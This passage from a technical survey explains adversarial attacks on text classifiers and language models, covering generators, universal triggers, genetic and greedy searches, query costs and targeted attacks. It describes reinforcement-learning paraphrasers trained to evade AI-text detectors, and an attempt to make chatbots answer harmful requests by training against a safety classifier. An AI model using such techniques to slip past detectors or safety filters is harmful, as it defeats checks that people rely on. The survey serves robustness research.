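1. Train an encoder and decoder to copy reviews, with the category as an extra input. Separately, train a classifier to recognize the category.
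2. Give the decoder a different category, and adjust it until the classifier assigns its output to that category. This stage also uses Gumbel-Softmax, which made training unstable until the researchers tuned the temperature.
3. To attack a review, produce a version for each of the other categories and keep the one with the largest error by the victim.

The method assumes that changing a review's category doesn't change its sentiment. To support this assumption, Wang and colleagues trained the category classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so that sentiment would do little to help it recognize the category. But they kept each review's original sentiment label and reported no check by human readers.

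Their examples cast some doubt on the assumption. In one positive review of a knife, the reviewer "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The version for phones begins "amazing case", but "only switched" has become "only problem". Most readers would probably still call it positive, so the victim's "negative" is an error, but unlike the original, the new review mentions a problem. In another example, "good fluffy, southern mystery" became "good fabric, no thin", and the meaning of "no thin" is unclear.

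The category isn't really independent of sentiment either. In the same mystery review, "not as predictable as some" was praise. Predictability is a fault in a plot but a virtue in clothing sizes, so a faithful change of category can reverse what a phrase implies.

In the transfer experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained the victim model, which then correctly labelled only 49.3% of the CAT-Gen texts that had fooled it before, compared with 82.9% of those from the 2018 genetic attack. They took this as a sign that CAT-Gen was the more robust attack, but a score near 50% on a two-way choice is also what you'd expect if the sentiment of many of the texts had become unclear.

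Shen, Li and Chen (2022) suggest in *KATG* why changing the product in a review can fool a classifier. If a phone appears mostly in negative reviews, the classifier learns to treat its name as a sign of a negative review. Their generator exploits this by combining a review with six reviews of the opposite class, chosen because they contain such words. In one example, it turned praise for a bicycle into "Amazing Iphone4s, used it for so long", followed by a complaint about an old Blackberry, and the classifier labelled the result negative. The swap from knives to phones in CAT-Gen may have worked the same way.

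Shen and colleagues designed these texts to train more robust classifiers. Classifiers trained on them averaged 84.5% accuracy under other attacks, compared with 77.1% for classifiers trained on CAT-Gen's texts. The two averages cover different attacks, because each excludes the method's own attack and includes the other's. On the three attacks included in both, the classifiers trained on Shen and colleagues' texts were 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate.

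In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) also begin by identifying the words that most influence a classifier's answers. They then train a generative model to write text from those words and a desired label. Annotators found the results considerably more natural than those of artificial attacks, but *NaturalAdversaries* reports that such texts are often less effective at fooling the classifier.

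### One phrase for every text

A trigger is even cheaper to use because the attacker puts the same phrase in front of every text. The ARAE-based attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, by Song, Yu and colleagues, doesn't retrain the generator. It takes one that was trained on ordinary text and searches its latent space once per class of text:

1. Draw a random vector n₀ and decode it into a phrase.
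2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of texts with the same label, and compute the gradient of the victim's error with respect to the vector. A technique similar to Gumbel-Softmax carries the gradient through the choice of words.
3. Move the vector in the direction that increases the error. If it is now more than 10 away from n₀, pull it back to that distance, since vectors far from the start tend to give poor text.
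4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and run the whole procedure from 256 starting vectors.
5. Choose the phrase with the lowest value of m₁ + 0.05 · m₂, where m₁ is the victim's accuracy and m₂ is how improbable the phrase is under the language model GPT-2.

The last column below shows a control experiment that used no gradient, only the most damaging of 256 random ARAE phrases. All phrases have eight words.

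| Texts attacked | Trigger | Accuracy before | With trigger | With best random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 89.0% | 27.0% | 43.2% |
| Negative reviews | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 82.6% | 8.6% | 39.7% |
| Entailment | some black women taking the photo last month | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | the man drowned in hospital and died in | 86.5% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
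| Contradiction | they are helping for training achievement for a | 79.8% | 26.8% | 42.8% |

The results on reviews are more impressive. The researchers banned a list of sentiment words from the triggers, and the gradient clearly helped. Even the three words "combined energy efficiency" reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 20.0%. Some triggers, such as the one about an accident, still have an emotional tone, but a reader would hardly mistake them for the reviewer's opinion of the film.

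The results on entailment are much weaker evidence, because the trigger goes in front of the hypothesis and adds a claim to it. A photo caption about two dogs entails "There are animals outdoors", but not a sentence that also mentions women taking a photo last month. The victim is then right to stop answering "entailment". That would explain why random phrases worked just as well. It would also explain why the victim's accuracy fell less on contradictions, because adding a claim to a false sentence usually leaves it false.

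Human raters judged how natural the triggers were, but not whether the labels still applied. They preferred the ARAE trigger 77.78% of the time over one from an earlier gradient attack, which produced strings such as "drown soggy timeout". When they rated texts individually, they found 44.27% of the ARAE attack's texts natural, compared with 22.84% of the earlier attack's and 83.11% of real texts.

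Among the 256 candidate phrases for negative reviews, GPT-2's fluency score was almost uncorrelated with the victim model's accuracy (correlation −0.08), so the attacker could pick a phrase that was both fluent and effective.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, gets readable triggers without a GAN. It keeps only words that fit common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and uses GPT-2 to penalize improbable phrases. Its triggers reduced accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. But one of them is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which at the start of a rave review may well make a reader doubt that the review is positive. Just adding "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy from 91% to 38%.

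Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating natural adversarial examples with universal perturbations for text classification*, object that even a natural phrase looks out of place in front of an unrelated text. They use an inverter to find each sentence's position in ARAE's latent space, shift every position by the same amount in the same direction, and decode the results, which changes each sentence as a whole. On SNLI, this lowered a classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 88.35% to 2.26%. Entailment is again the easiest label to make wrong by accident, since almost any new detail in the hypothesis will mean that it no longer follows from the premise.

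### Language models rewarded for fooling the victim

Recent generators are language models that already write fluently, trained by reinforcement learning to fool a classifier. This also removes the need for Gumbel-Softmax. Let A(x′|x) be the probability that the generator turns text x into x′, and r the reward for x′, such as the fall in the victim's confidence in the correct answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, estimate the gradient of the average reward from b sampled texts as

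(1/b) Σ r(x′, x) · ∇ log A(x′|x)

The gradient ∇ is taken only with respect to the generator's weights. The victim model supplies the reward r, a single number for each finished text, so score-based access is enough. Training makes high-reward rewrites more likely.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) applied this idea to detectors of AI-written text. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to paraphrase 10,000 machine-written texts, and rewarded it when two detectors gave the paraphrase a low score. They also rewarded similarity to the original, with a tenth of the weight, to prevent outputs such as empty or unrelated text. After training, the model writes one paraphrase per text without querying any detector.

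They tested it on four detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. On average, the detectors missed 97.6% of the paraphrases. The two detectors not used in training caught 0.2% and 8.9%. Even before the attack, when given one machine-written and one human-written text, the detectors ranked the pair correctly only about 79% of the time.

A paraphrase by a machine is still machine-written, so this attack can't change the correct label in the way that adding "bad" to a review can. It can still lose the meaning. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, made preserving it a condition of training: the average similarity to the original, measured by comparing the two texts' words in context, had to be at least 0.85. Training adjusts a weight λ after each step:

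λ ← max(0, λ − η(s − 0.85))

Here s is the current average similarity and η is a small step size. When s is below 0.85, λ rises and similarity gets more weight in the reward; above 0.85, λ falls and evasion gets more weight.

The outcome resembles that of removing the discriminators from the 2020 generator. Training for evasion alone gave a success rate of 89.5% but broke the similarity condition. Training with the condition lowered success to 72.5%, at a similarity of 0.857. Plain paraphrasing had almost the same similarity, 0.854, but succeeded only 3% of the time, so the training taught the model something besides rewording. The condition applies only to average similarity, so individual texts can still differ more from their originals.

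Other models can also be used to check that a rewording keeps its meaning. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) trains a paraphraser to reword test questions so that one target model gets them wrong while reference models keep their original answers. If a rewording had changed the correct answer, the reference models would probably have changed theirs too. The training then favours the paraphrases that scored best on both criteria.

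Chen and colleagues stayed closer to word substitution. Their BERT-based generator suggests 40 replacements for each of the three most influential words, and a short search tries them on the victim classifier. On SNLI, this reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.03% with an average of 13 queries. The same search with an untrained BERT reduced it to 5.73%, so training accounts for only a small part of the effect. The final version gave no weight to similarity in its reward and has no rule about grammar. In one published example, it changed the classifier's answer by replacing "people." with "peopleg".

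### What the attacker gives up

A trained generator requires access to the victim model during training rather than during the attack. Ren and colleagues needed the victim's weights. Reinforcement learning needs only scores, but it needs many of them. StealthRL's training involved about 240,000 scored paraphrases, with eight for each text in each of three passes through the data. An attacker who can't send that many queries has to train against a substitute model.

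That works better the more the stand-in resembles the real victim. StealthRL's paraphrases transferred well between detectors. Song and colleagues' triggers, made to fool an LSTM, lowered BERT's accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones. Chen and colleagues also tried to get chatbots to answer harmful requests, and trained their generator against a safety classifier instead of the chatbots. When they tested it on GPT-5.4-mini, the same classifier still classified 92.6% of the responses as safe, compared with 97.7% for the untrained generator.

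The generator can also stop working when the victim model changes. When Ren and colleagues retrained their victim on thousands of generated reviews, its accuracy on new ones from the same generator rose from zero to over 90%, with no loss on real reviews. An attacker would then have to retrain the generator. The victim had probably learned to recognize the generator's style as well as the sentiment, because it matched the intended labels over 90% of the time, while people disagreed with about a quarter of them.

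Text written from scratch also has no original whose content it must keep. A spammer with a particular message to send therefore can't use this method, but could still use rewriting or paraphrasing. The lack of an original is less of a problem for an engineer who wants many test cases. Ren and colleagues generated a million reviews, and on average less than 18% of the four-word sequences in each review appeared in the training data.

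## Where the time goes

Most of the computation in the genetic algorithm and the GAN search can be calculated from the published settings with simple arithmetic. Measured times are harder to compare because they depend on the hardware and the victim model.

### The cost of the genetic attack

With the settings of Alzantot and colleagues, the attack calls Perturb 60 times to create the first population, then 59 times in each of up to 20 generations:

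60 + 20 × 59 = 1,240 calls

Each call scores up to eight substitutes with the language model and tries up to four of them on the victim. A full run can therefore take up to 9,920 language-model scores and 4,960 victim queries. These are calculated upper limits, not measurements. A run can take fewer because the attack stops once it succeeds, and many words have fewer than four close neighbours.

The algorithm also looks up the fitness of all 60 texts at the start of each generation, which could add 1,200 queries. But Perturb has already obtained those scores, so a program that stores them can skip this step. Storing scores avoids even more queries when the text is short. In a nine-word hypothesis, the first 60 calls can try at most 36 different texts (nine words with four substitutes each), so at least 204 of the 240 queries would be repeats. The published pseudocode also wastes up to 236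 queries on a last generation, because it stops without checking whether any of those texts succeeded.

On a single Titan X graphics card, a successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average for a film review and 5 seconds for an entailment pair. These averages leave out failed attacks, many of which probably ran for all 20 generations and took longer.

The language model probably took a large share of this time, though Alzantot and colleagues don't say how much. The attack can call the language model twice as often as it calls the victim, and the film-review victim was a small network with 128 units. People who run TextAttack's version of the attack get a warning that the language model is very slow. Reducing the number of queries to the victim might therefore save less time than expected.

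### The cost of the GAN search

The outward search of Zhao, Dua and Singh takes 100 samples in every shell of width 0.01 and queries the victim about each one. The cost therefore grows with the distance to the first success:

| Classifier | Average distance | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 1,400 |
| TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 2,600 |

The last column is again a calculation, and it is rough because the distances come from the faster, coarse-to-fine search. Images would take far more queries. For handwritten digits, the researchers used 5,000 samples per shell, and the average distance against the weaker of two classifiers was 1.24. That works out to 620,000 queries.

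Query counts also help to explain the fourfold gain from the coarse-to-fine search. Each round uses 100 queries however wide the range is, so if each round halves the range, narrowing it from 1 to less than 0.01 takes seven rounds, or 700 queries. The final inward search adds 100 queries for each thin shell. The coarse-to-fine search should therefore save the most queries when the nearest success is far away, since an outward search has to pass through every shell before it.

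Many of these queries are also redundant, because the published procedure sends the original sentence to the victim again each time a nearby vector decodes to it. A program could skip the repeats, but it would still have to decode each vector to find them.

### Why both searches waste queries

Both searches have to test changes to find out which ones matter. The genetic attack is more likely to change words with many close neighbours, but these aren't necessarily the words that affect the victim model's output.

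Suppose a 100-word review has 60 words that the attack can change, all with equally many neighbours, and the victim's answer depends mostly on three of them. Each call to Perturb then has a 5% chance of picking one of those three. The first population would take 240 queries and contain about three useful changes. Deleting each of the 100 words in turn and measuring the victim's confidence each time would reveal all three important words in 100 queries.

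The GAN search has the same problem. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random step is nearly perpendicular to the useful direction, with typically only about a tenth of its length along it. Each failed step also provides little information because the search receives only labels.

An attacker who targets many texts can use information from earlier attacks in later ones. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on all the queries from earlier attacks to estimate which words tend to appear in successful ones. Their genetic attack then favoured those words. On film reviews, it needed 212 queries per text, compared with 6,493 for the ordinary genetic attack, and reduced BERT's accuracy to 13.6% instead of 45.7%.

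Not all of that thirtyfold saving comes from the regression. Li and Yang also reduced the population to about 5 and raised the limit on generations to about 140, and they took the figures for the ordinary attack from another paper. Their test with a greedy search is a cleaner comparison. With the new way of ranking words, the search used 430 queries instead of 1,134 and succeeded slightly more often, but it changed more words.

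They also estimated that 1,000 queries of 500 characters each would cost between $0.50 and $1 at Google's cloud prices. A full run of the 2018 attack would cost about five times as much.

### Sampling one text at a time

The attack of Zhang and colleagues has no population. It uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a general method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The attack goes through the text word by word, proposes an edit at each one (a replacement, an insertion or a deletion), and accepts or rejects it at random. It samples from this distribution:

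π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(x)

LM(x) is the probability of the text x under a language model, and C(x) is the probability that the victim gives to the wrong label. The chance of accepting a move from x to x′ is:

α = min(1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / π(x) g(x′ | x))

Here g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The g terms correct for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. Suppose they cancel out, and an edit makes the text half as likely but raises the probability of the wrong label from 0.2 to 0.3. Then α is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the attack accepts the edit 75% of the time. It always accepts an edit that raises both probabilities. Accepting some worse edits helps the search escape dead ends.

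To propose a replacement, the attack uses two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, to pick 30 words that fit the gap. It then tests each word with a query to the victim model, because the chance of proposing a word depends on how well it works. Zhang and colleagues limited the attack to 200 proposals, or about 6,000 queries.

The white-box version also uses the victim's gradient to choose the 30 words. It prefers words whose embeddings lie in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely. The table shows the average number of queries, with success rates in brackets:

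| Attack | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 1,427.5 (98.7%) | 971.9 (76.8%) |
| Metropolis–Hastings, black-box | 1,372.1 (98.7%) | 681.7 (86.6%) |
| Metropolis–Hastings, with gradients | 748.2 (99.9%) | 525.0 (88.6%) |

On film reviews, replacing the population with a single text cut the number of queries by only 4%. Adding the gradient cut the remaining queries by almost half, and the share of accepted proposals rose from 17.9% to 34.4%. Guiding the search seems to have mattered much more than the choice between a population and a single text.

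The comparison with the genetic attack isn't quite fair, though, because the new attack doesn't require a replacement to have a similar meaning. In one entailment pair, the premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the hypothesis is "a male has a device near his mouth". The black-box version changed the end of the hypothesis to "near his car", and the victim model's answer changed from entailment to neutral, which is correct for the new hypothesis. Yoo and colleagues make the same criticism of the comparison, and they left the method out of their benchmark because they couldn't replicate its results.

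### Why greedy search does so well

Greedy search with ranked words, the method behind TextFooler, finds the important words without gradients. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the victim model's confidence falls. It then takes the words in order of importance, tries every permitted substitute for each, and keeps the best one. For a text with W words and T substitutes per word, the ranking takes W queries and the swaps take at most another W × T. In a 100-word text with eight substitutes per word, a search that succeeds after five swaps takes 140 queries.

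Yoo and colleagues compared this method with four others, giving all of them the same substitutes and constraints. Plain greedy search has no ranking and tries every possible swap in the text at every step. Beam search does the same but keeps the b best texts instead of one. In the formulas below, p is the size of the population and g is the number of generations. The results are for BERT with WordNet synonyms, any wrong label counts as a success, and the average number of queries per successful attack is in brackets:

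| Search | Queries grow with | Yelp reviews | Single-sentence film reviews | SNLI entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W × T | 54.3% (238) | 54.0% (40) | 46.7% (30) |
| Greedy, random order | W × T | 53.9% (118) | 53.4% (24) | 46.2% (11) |
| Plain greedy | W² × T | 63.2% (1,480) | 59.4% (69) | 49.6% (19) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 67.3% (9,674) | 65.8% (303) | 52.6% (49) |
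| Genetic | g × p × T | 62.1% (8,257) | 65.6% (1,063) | 52.2% (250) |
| Swarm | g × p × W × T | 74.9% (28,971) | 65.4% (2,078) | 51.9% (975) |

On Yelp reviews, the genetic algorithm used 35 times as many queries as the ranked search, and its success rate was 7.8 points higher. Plain greedy search beat the genetic algorithm with less than a fifth of the queries. Across 15 combinations of victim, dataset and source of substitutes, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

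Greedy search works well when the effects of separate swaps roughly add up. If one swap lowers the victim's confidence by 10 points, another lowers it by 8, and the two together lower it by about 18, the attacker can pick the strongest individual swaps without searching through combinations. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular, meaning that each additional swap helps less the more swaps the attacker has already made. Greedy methods tend to come close to the best solution to such problems, because few swaps are useless alone but powerful together.

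With WordNet synonyms, taking the words in random order succeeded almost as often as ranking them by deletion and used about half as many queries on Yelp reviews, because the attack didn't have to delete every word first. So most of the reduction in queries compared with the genetic algorithm must come from trying each word's substitutes once, keeping the best and moving on. But random order changed more of the words in Yelp reviews, at 11.2% compared with 9.4% for ranking by deletion and 4.8% for plain greedy search. With sememe-based substitutes, it also succeeded much less often than ranking by deletion, at 72.3% compared with 91.9%.

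Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, made the ranking itself cheaper. Their attack gives each word a score that is the product of two numbers:

- The first is how much attention the word receives from a separate network, which the attacker has trained on other data. This requires no queries to the victim.
- The second is how much the word's substitutes can change the victim's confidence. To avoid trying them all, the attack converts each altered text into a vector and reduces the vector to five bits. Each bit records which side of a random plane the vector is on. Texts with the same five bits are probably similar, so the attack queries the victim about only one of them.

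If a word has 12 substitutes and the altered texts fall into three groups, ranking that word takes three queries instead of 12.

Against BERT on film reviews, the new method averaged 379 queries with the genetic attack's substitutes, compared with 7,945 for the genetic algorithm, and succeeded slightly more often (71.1% compared with 66.3%). With the swarm's substitutes, it averaged 737 queries compared with 81,351, and succeeded slightly less often (97.4% compared with 99.0%). Maheshwary and colleagues conclude that the genetic attack needs at least 20 times as many queries as the new method, and the swarm at least 50 times as many. But their results range from about 16 to 36 times as many for the genetic attack and from 35 to 132 times for the swarm.

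These comparisons are also with methods that need very many queries. In attacks on BERT using film reviews, the reduction relative to TextFooler was only about a third, from 1,130 queries to 750.

### When a population still helps

In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the swarm had the highest success rate on long reviews, so it may be worth using when queries are unlimited and small gains in success rate matter. On average, though, it needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search to raise the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, even excluding one extreme case.

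A population-based search can also help when the text is short and greedy search runs out of options. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, gave several attacks the same substitute words and required each attack to produce a particular wrong label. On SNLI against BERT, a greedy search with ranked words succeeded 45.1% of the time, the genetic attack 64.7% and the swarm attack 78.4%. A greedy search can't undo a bad swap, and in an eight-word sentence one bad swap can use up much of the change the attack is allowed.

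But keeping several candidates doesn't require evolution. An ordinary beam search takes one word at a time and swaps it in every text it has kept, so if changing that word was a mistake, all of them contain it. Zhao, Ge and colleagues modified this search to also keep the texts from the previous round, so it can leave a word unchanged. With one text selected per round, their version succeeded more often than the ordinary one did with six. Its success rate on SNLI was 79.7%, slightly higher than the swarm's. On film reviews it succeeded every time with an average of 1,313 queries, compared with 5,246 for the swarm and 6,914 for the genetic attack.

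The swarm needed fewer queries than the genetic attack in that test, but more than three times as many on Yelp reviews in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues. Their version of the swarm tries every possible swap in a text before choosing one as a mutation, which probably explains much of the difference. Query counts depend on the implementation as well as the algorithm.

### Attacks with a tight limit on queries

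Maintaining a population is especially hard when the attacker sees only labels and has few queries. The hard-label genetic attack described earlier evolves 30 texts for up to 100 generations. It has to check at least once that each new text still fools the victim, so a full run takes at least about 3,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000, it would have to stop after about a third of its generations.

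TextHoaxer, the attack that Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *Text Hoaxer*, designed for this situation, improves a single text. It starts in the same way, by replacing words at random until the label changes. It then lists the difference between each new word's embedding and the original's, and tries to make these differences smaller in repeated rounds:

1. Add a small random change to all the differences, and replace each resulting vector with the nearest permitted synonym. This gives a slightly different text.
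2. Query the victim to make sure that this text still fools it.
3. Measure whether the text is more or less similar to the original than before. If it is more similar, move the differences in the direction of the random change. If it is less similar, move them the opposite way.
4. Shrink the differences a little, and test whether restoring individual words improves the similarity.

The third step estimates the gradient of the similarity, not of the victim model's error. The attacker can compute similarity on their own machine, so only checking the label uses queries.

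Ye and colleagues gave every attack the same random starting text and 1,000 queries. On single-sentence film reviews against BERT, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 14.5% for the hard-label genetic attack, and its texts had an average similarity to the originals of 67.3%, compared with 62.5%. On SNLI, the similarity was 38.7% compared with 35.9%. But when people ranked the texts of six attacks by similarity to the original, these two attacks had the same average rank. The improvement in the automatic score may have been too small for readers to notice.

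Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *HQA-Attack* that rough gradient estimates also waste queries. Their attack puts more effort into restoring original words. Earlier hard-label attacks rank the words once and restore them in that order, although each restored word changes how much restoring the others would help. HQA-Attack works out the best word to restore next after every restoration. Restoring ten changed words this way takes at most 55 checks (10 + 9 + … + 1), and usually far fewer if the program tries the most promising word first.

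When HQA-Attack can't restore a word, it looks for a closer synonym by sampling a few instead of trying the whole list. It keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while still fooling the victim, then samples some of that word's synonyms to estimate which direction in the embedding space improves similarity further. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that it produces more similar texts with fewer changed words than the genetic attack and TextHoaxer do at the same budget. They also tested it on commercial services from Google and Alibaba.

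### Fewer queries don't always mean less time

The number of queries is a good stand-in for running time only if the queries take up most of that time. GAversary, the genetic attack from 2026, is a good counterexample. Singh and colleagues measured both quantities on single-sentence film reviews. In the table, the queries are averages per text and the times are totals for the same set of texts:

| Victim | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
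|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 59.3 queries, 666 s | 15.6 queries, 117 s | 91.7 queries, 66 s |
| WordLSTM | 57.2 queries, 492 s | 14.5 queries, 116 s | 88.8 queries, 98 s |
| BERT | 63.1 queries, 1,484 s | 17.7 queries, 400 s | 132.6 queries, 1,547 s |

Against WordCNN, GAversary made 50% more queries than BAE but finished in a tenth of the time. BAE runs BERT to find replacements, which takes much longer than querying WordCNN, while GAversary only looks up embeddings. When the victim is BERT, each query is slow too, and GAversary loses its speed advantage. It took 23 times as long against BERT as against WordCNN, although its number of queries rose by less than half.

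The query counts look low. If each text starts with five edits, a population of 20 needs 100 mutations, and each mutation tries several words on the victim model. That should take more than the reported 92 queries before the first round of selection. The software may count only queries whose answers it hasn't already stored, but the paper doesn't explain this.

The attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, by contrast, reduced queries by a larger factor than time. On 500 Yelp reviews against BERT with WordNet synonyms, it took 1 hour, compared with 2.5 hours for TextFooler, 10 for the genetic attack and 72 for the swarm attack. It was 10 times faster than the genetic attack, but had used 22 times fewer queries in a separate test on Yelp reviews with different substitutes. Converting all the altered texts into vectors probably offset some of the time saved, since it takes time but no queries.

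### Paying for the search in advance

With a trained generator, nearly all the time goes into training. Ren and colleagues trained theirs in one to three hours, after which it produced a text in 0.014 seconds. At 43.5 seconds per success, the 2018 genetic attack could alter between 80 and 250 film reviews in the time the generator took to train. For fewer texts than that, training a generator probably isn't worth the time.

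The genetic attack is too slow to replace the generator for producing very large numbers of texts. A million texts would take the generator about four hours and the genetic attack about 16 months on one graphics card. These figures are only a rough guide because the hardware and the victim models were different, but no plausible difference in equipment would explain so large a gap.

StealthRL scored 240,000 paraphrases, which is about as many queries as 48 full runs of the genetic attack at 4,960 queries each. An attacker with only a few dozen texts would use fewer queries by running a separate search for each text, and fewer still with a greedy search.

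## When an attacker can choose the wrong answer

A spammer needs a filter to make one particular error, labelling spam as "not spam". When a model has only two labels, any error is the one the attacker wants. When it has three or more, or writes text, the attacker has to steer it towards a specific error. The genetic attack has a built-in way to do this, but the GAN search does not.

### The genetic attack aims at a label

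The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses the probability of the chosen label as its fitness score. One query returns the probabilities of all the labels, so targeting a label takes no extra queries per candidate, but it can make the search harder. Suppose the victim model gives a hypothesis 50% entailment, 40% neutral and 10% contradiction. An untargeted attack succeeds once it moves slightly more than 5 points from entailment to neutral. An attack aimed at contradiction has to raise that label from 10% to more than a third.

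The 2018 experiments tested this ability only on the entailment task. The attack always tried to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, so the 70% success rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could change an answer to or from "neutral".

Later versions often dropped the target. In the TextAttack library by Morris and colleagues, the recipes for the genetic attack and the particle swarm both accept any wrong label. The library offers targeted classification as a separate goal, but of its sixteen recipes, only DeepWordBug, which misspells words, is listed with that goal. When Zhang and colleagues reran the genetic attack on entailment, one of the successes they published changed the prediction from "entailment" to "neutral", which the original experiment would not have counted as a success.

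Papers use the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" inconsistently. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, describes its texts as "targeted", although TextAttack lists the attack as untargeted. Cheng, Yi and colleagues write in *Seq2Sick* (2018) that the GAN attack can only be untargeted, but their table of earlier work lists it among the attacks that aim at a class.

The swarm attack gives a rough idea of what aiming costs, because two teams ran it on entailment with a chosen label and two accepted any wrong label. All four attacked BERT:

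| Test | Counts as success | SST-2 (two labels) | SNLI (three labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | The chosen label | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Zhao, Ge and colleagues | The chosen label | – | 78.4% |
| Morris and colleagues | Any wrong label | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| HydraText comparison | Any wrong label | – | 91.9% |

On SST-2, where the two goals are the same, the original and the TextAttack version did equally well. On SNLI, the success rate was about 13 points lower when the attacker had to reach a chosen label. The four tests used different copies of BERT, and TextAttack's version had more synonyms to choose from. These differences may explain some of the gap, though the extra synonyms made no visible difference on SST-2.

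### The GAN search stops at any wrong answer

Zhao, Dua and Singh's search stops as soon as a sentence changes the victim's answer, whatever the new answer is, so the attacker can't choose it. For the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog", two of their three classifiers switched from "contradiction" to "entailment" and the third switched to "neutral".

Aiming the search only requires a different stopping rule: instead of f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x), the attacker waits for f(G(z̃)) = t. The cost depends on how common the wanted label is. Let q be the share of samples that change the answer, and r the share of those that give label t. The expected number of samples until the first success is then:

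1/q for any wrong answer, and 1/(q · r) for the chosen one

If 5 of every 100 samples change the answer and one of those five gives the label the attacker wants, the attacker needs on average 20 samples to cause any error and five times as many, 100, to get that label.

The published search always takes 100 samples per shell, so some of the added difficulty of getting a chosen wrong answer would show up as greater distance from the original input. At these rates, 100 samples include at least one wrong answer 99.4% of the time but the wanted answer only 63.4% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the search would have to move on to the next shell in more than a third of cases.

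If errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, r would be 1/2 for entailment and 1/3 for news stories in four categories. In practice, r may well be zero near the original sentence, and then taking more samples at that distance won't help. If the nearest wrong answer is at a distance of 0.14 and the nearest one with the wanted label is at 0.26, an outward search would need less than twice as many queries to reach the second. The loss of meaning would probably matter more than the extra queries, because these are the average distances for the LSTM and the TreeLSTM, and raters found the TreeLSTM's sentences much less similar to the originals.

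The search can't move towards the wanted label because it uses only the victim's top answer. An attacker with score-based access could keep the samples for which the victim gives label t the highest probability and continue the search from those, as the genetic attack does with edited texts. Zhao, Dua and Singh did not try this.

An attacker can also train a generator to aim for a particular wrong label t by including t in the loss, as Ren and colleagues do. The attacker then has to choose t before training and would need to train the generator further to change it. Ren and colleagues used only positive and negative reviews, so their results don't show whether the generator could aim for one wrong label out of several.

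### Testing a translation for a chosen property

Zhao, Dua and Singh also attacked Google Translate, as it stood in October 2017, this time with a specific aim. A translation has no label, and almost any change to an English sentence changes the German, so searching for just any different translation would be useless. They replaced the victim model's label with a yes-or-no test of the translation, which they call a probing function, and the search continues until the result changes from no to yes. Because the test has only two outcomes, an untargeted search still ends with the result the attacker wants, as it does on two-label reviews. Some attacks on chat models work similarly, using a second model to judge whether a reply has the wanted property.

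The first test checked whether the German translation contained the word "stehen" ("stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google translated as "Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank".

This is a correct translation. The word "stehen" appears because the English now contains "stand", and the same is true of the other published examples. In one of them, "People sitting on the floor" became "People standing on the field". Because the translator made no mistake, these sentences are not adversarial in the usual sense. Zhao, Dua and Singh write that the examples don't reveal a vulnerability but might help a German speaker learn English.

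The second test looked for dropped verbs. It passed only if the English sentence contained two particular verbs and the German contained just one of them. The table gives three of the results, with the German translated back into English:

| English sentence found by the search | What the German said |
|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | People sitting in a living room. |
| A man walking down a street playing. | A man playing along a street. |
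| She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | She cooks for a wedding. |

These are real errors, since each translation leaves something out. Some of the English is awkward, which may have contributed. Unlike the "stehen" test, this one checks the input as well as the output, so the search can't pass it just by deleting a verb from the English.

### Steering towards a word with gradients

Random sampling could find "stehen" because the generator had learned from photo captions, which are full of people sitting and standing. It would probably take far longer to produce a word that rarely fits. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains that targeting is much harder in translation than in classification because a translation model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With only a few classes, an attacker just has to push the text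 across a boundary. The paper's attack tried to replace one word of a translation with the model's nth most likely choice, and it succeeded less than a tenth as often with the 100th most likely word as with the second.

Seq2Sick, the white-box attack of Cheng and colleagues, lets the chosen keyword appear anywhere in the output. Let z_p(y) be the model's score for word y at position p. For a keyword k, the attack tries to minimize:

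L = min_p max(−ε, max_{y≠k} z_p(y) − z_p(k))

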